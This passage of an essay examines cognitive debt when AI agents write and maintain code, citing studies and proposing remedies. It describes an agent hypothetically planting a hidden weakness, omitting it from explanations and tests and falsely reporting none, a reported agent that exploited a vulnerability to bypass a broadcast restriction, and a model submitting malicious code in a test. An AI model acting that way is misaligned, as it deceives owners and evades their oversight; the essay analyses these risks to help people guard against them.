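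Most students preferred the AI agent even though they recognised that they understood less when they used it. About 79% of their prompts to it simply copied the task's requirements. One student asked what the point was of learning it all when AI could build it.

Other studies found little difference. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Different participants then extended these versions without AI. The first developer's use of AI made no significant difference to how long the second one took or to the quality of the code.

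This result is compatible with the others. The second group had never seen either version, so Borg and colleagues measured how easily newcomers could change the code, whereas Oertel and colleagues measured how well people knew code they had produced themselves. Code can be readable even if nobody at the company that owns it knows it. The participants also worked in late 2024, before coding agents were common, when assistants left more of the design to the programmer.

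In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao and colleagues studied people changing an existing program with GitHub Copilot. Participants worked faster and passed more tests, but the researchers detected no improvement in their understanding of the program. Oertel and colleagues report that this study had only 15 participants, and they cite another by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21, that found no major difference in understanding between people with and without AI. Experiments this small could easily miss a real difference. Alakmeh and colleagues also observed that people who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had access to it.

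### Cognitive debt and its remedies

Some researchers call the shortfall in understanding cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about its software and what they need to understand for present or future work. A team can therefore fall into debt without forgetting anything, because it has to make a harder change than before.

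*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students building a product in a course Storey taught. In week eight, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Storey distinguishes this problem from *intent debt*, which builds up when nobody records what the software is for and why it works the way it does. Suppose the fruit grower set the frost alarm at 2.5 degrees because the blossom suffers below 2 and the thermometer reads half a degree too high. The grower never writes this down and later sells the orchard. The new owner can read the code and see what it does, but won't know to lower the limit after buying an accurate thermometer. A coding agent can't recover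 the reason from the code either. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had the same problem at work, where some knowledge passes by word of mouth and the model has no way to get it.

Some interviewees took on cognitive debt knowingly. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt they had no choice but to keep going.

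Some teams then use AI agents to repair the code as well. An interviewee whose team couldn't understand its code described giving each bug to an AI system, asking it to find and fix the problem, and running the regression tests. This is similar to how engineers repair a neural network by retraining it.

In a survey of 80 people who build coding agents, Lyu and colleagues found that 53.9% rated handing repairs back to AI as effective. That was the lowest rating for any of the 12 practices in the survey, even though the respondents had more reason than most people to think well of coding agents. Lyu and colleagues say that handing back repairs bypasses the debt without repaying it and makes the team more dependent on AI.

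The dependence could also reinforce itself. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that people who accept code without thinking about it may become less able to judge the next change, and so leave even more to the agent. They present this as a question for researchers to investigate, not as a finding.

Their study reviews 76 texts, mostly articles and blog posts by people who develop software. The proposed remedies include these:

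- Before a change goes in, somebody has to explain what it does, how it can fail and why they chose this approach.
- Changes stay small enough for a person to review in one sitting.
- The team writes down the reasons for its decisions as well as the decisions.
- Programmers work in pairs or take turns explaining parts of the system to one another.

Storey recommends similar practices. She also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design, which may help the team understand it.

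Most of this advice is sensible but untested. Balepur and colleagues offer a little evidence about careful review. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time correctly answered 78% of the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who had the changes accepted automatically. But the groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the careful students already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the average for students who had written their own code, so explaining a change may not teach as much as making it.

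A team could use the removal test to check whether its remedies work. Every few months, it could pick a real fault, switch off the agents for a day and see whether anyone can fix it. Tavantzis and colleagues mention a milder version, checking every three months whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often. They advise against using such checks to judge individuals, because people who expect a bad mark have a reason to hide what they don't know.

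### When the same agent writes, explains and repairs the code

A neural network does not normally maintain itself. The network that examines mammograms doesn't choose its next training examples, explain its mistakes to the hospital or decide when a new version is ready. People do these things, using records and tests that exist outside the network. (AI companies are a partial exception, because a model's answers can end up in the next model's training data, as happened with the goblins.)

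A single coding agent may write a program, explain it to the owner, look for the cause of a failure and make the repair. Agents now also review code and produce tests, according to *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026), a report on two discussions among researchers and engineers in Singapore and New York. Each agent runs on a neural network whose weights nobody can read, so code that people could maintain by reading ends up maintained by a program that they can't maintain that way.

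This can cause trouble even if the agent is trying to help. Suppose the grower asks for an alarm when the temperature falls below 2.5 degrees. The agent uses the average over the past hour, so that a brief dip won't wake anybody. It writes a test in which the temperature stays at 1 degree for two hours, and the test passes. It tells the grower that the alarm sounds below 2.5 degrees. The code, the test and the explanation seem to agree, but a sharp frost of 20 minutes could damage the blossom without setting off the alarm.

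Tests based on the agent's misunderstandings protect the owner much less, just as a backup is less useful if it fails in the same conditions as the network.

An agent with aims of its own could exploit this position. It could leave a weakness in a program, omit the weakness from its explanation and write tests that don't cover it. If the owner later asked the agent to look for weaknesses, it could report that there were none. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, during a test, a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project.

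Keeping a weakness hidden for years would be harder than planting one, because an agent normally loses its memory when a session ends. A later copy would have to find the weakness in the code and decide to leave it there. But copies of the same model have the same weights, so the tendency that led one copy to plant the weakness might lead the next to protect it, even if they never communicate.

An agent can also get around a safeguard just to finish its task. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a working product whose agent was not allowed to broadcast messages. The agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got past the restriction. The recommended remedy is to enforce such limits outside the agent's instructions, for example by giving it fewer permissions and requiring a person to approve risky actions. About 81% of the survey's respondents rated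 this effective, a far larger share than approved of handing repairs back to agents.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system planning it. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation. This dependence gives people influence, which they gradually lose as AI systems take over the work, and competition makes it hard to refuse each further handover.

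Companies could gradually come to depend on AI agents to maintain their software. A company might stop reading its code because competitors that don't read theirs release new features sooner. Its programmers would get out of practice, and some would leave. If the agents managed well, the company wouldn't replace them. A few years later, returning to human maintenance would mean finding programmers who can take over millions of unfamiliar lines, at a time when fewer people may be learning how. Programmers who understand a system can also refuse to build something harmful into it, and they lose that influence once nobody needs them.

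Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control, but they don't show how far this has gone in software. Their argument also depends on the steps being hard to reverse. A company that can still repair its software when agents are unavailable has kept control of it, even if agents wrote all the code.

### What would keep the dependence in check

People can still read AI-written code, which they could never do with a network's weights. For this to help, a company needs people with enough skill and time, and reading either of the two large rewrites would take one person more than a year. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study missed a third of the errors planted in a short piece of unfamiliar code, and about one in eight of the places they marked was not a planted error. A weakness deliberately hidden in a large program would be harder to find. Shen and Tamkin's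 results suggest that fewer new programmers will be good at debugging if they learn their trade by delegating to AI. A company that wants to rely on readability should therefore have some of its programmers read the critical parts and occasionally repair them by hand, even when an agent would be quicker.

A rival supplier's model can check the work. The owner should give it the original request as well as the code, because the first agent's description may contain the same mistake as its program. In the frost example, a second model given only the code and its test might find nothing wrong, but one also given the grower's request could notice the hourly average. Finding no fault is reassuring only to the extent that the two models miss different errors, and Kelly and colleagues found that competing companies' models often share failures. Rival models seem unlikely to hide each other's mistakes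 deliberately, but an owner can't rule that out by reading their weights.

The participants in Roychoudhury and colleagues' discussions expected trust to rest mainly on specifications that a computer can check. As with a proof in Lean, a person still has to judge whether the specification describes what the owner wants, especially if an agent drafted it. Judging the specification takes less work than reading the whole program only if the specification is much shorter.

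Agents can also document and simplify the code they write. Documentation reduces dependence only if it is true and people learn enough from it to work without the agent. One of the texts that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed warns that an AI system may invent a confident-sounding reason for a decision when it doesn't know the real one. Storey worries that a team with plenty of generated documentation may appear to understand its software when nobody does. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their agent-written programs better when the programs were shorter and when comments made up a smaller proportion of them. The researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment, so it is only a hint, but it suggests that asking an agent for less code may help more than asking it for more explanation.

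Finally, people have always relied on experts. Few managers can read their company's software, and Storey notes that some people consider understanding it unnecessary because managers have always had to trust their staff. But managers can question an employee, ask another expert for a second opinion and take action against someone who deceives them. Software developer Alex Ewerlöf, in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), points out that an AI system can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a person has to remain accountable. He adds that nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand, which goes too far. The head of an airline is responsible for its aircraft without understanding the engines, because the airline employs people who do.

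Relying on agents in the same way would require somebody who understands the critical parts of the software, or checks that don't depend on the agent's own reports. It would also require someone to answer for the damage when those checks fail. A supplier could promise to pay, but money wouldn't restore a hospital's records system if the staff couldn't repair it. Agents' mistakes can also spread more widely than a human expert's. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so a bad update could reach all of them in the same week, whereas an incompetent programmer harms one employer at a time.
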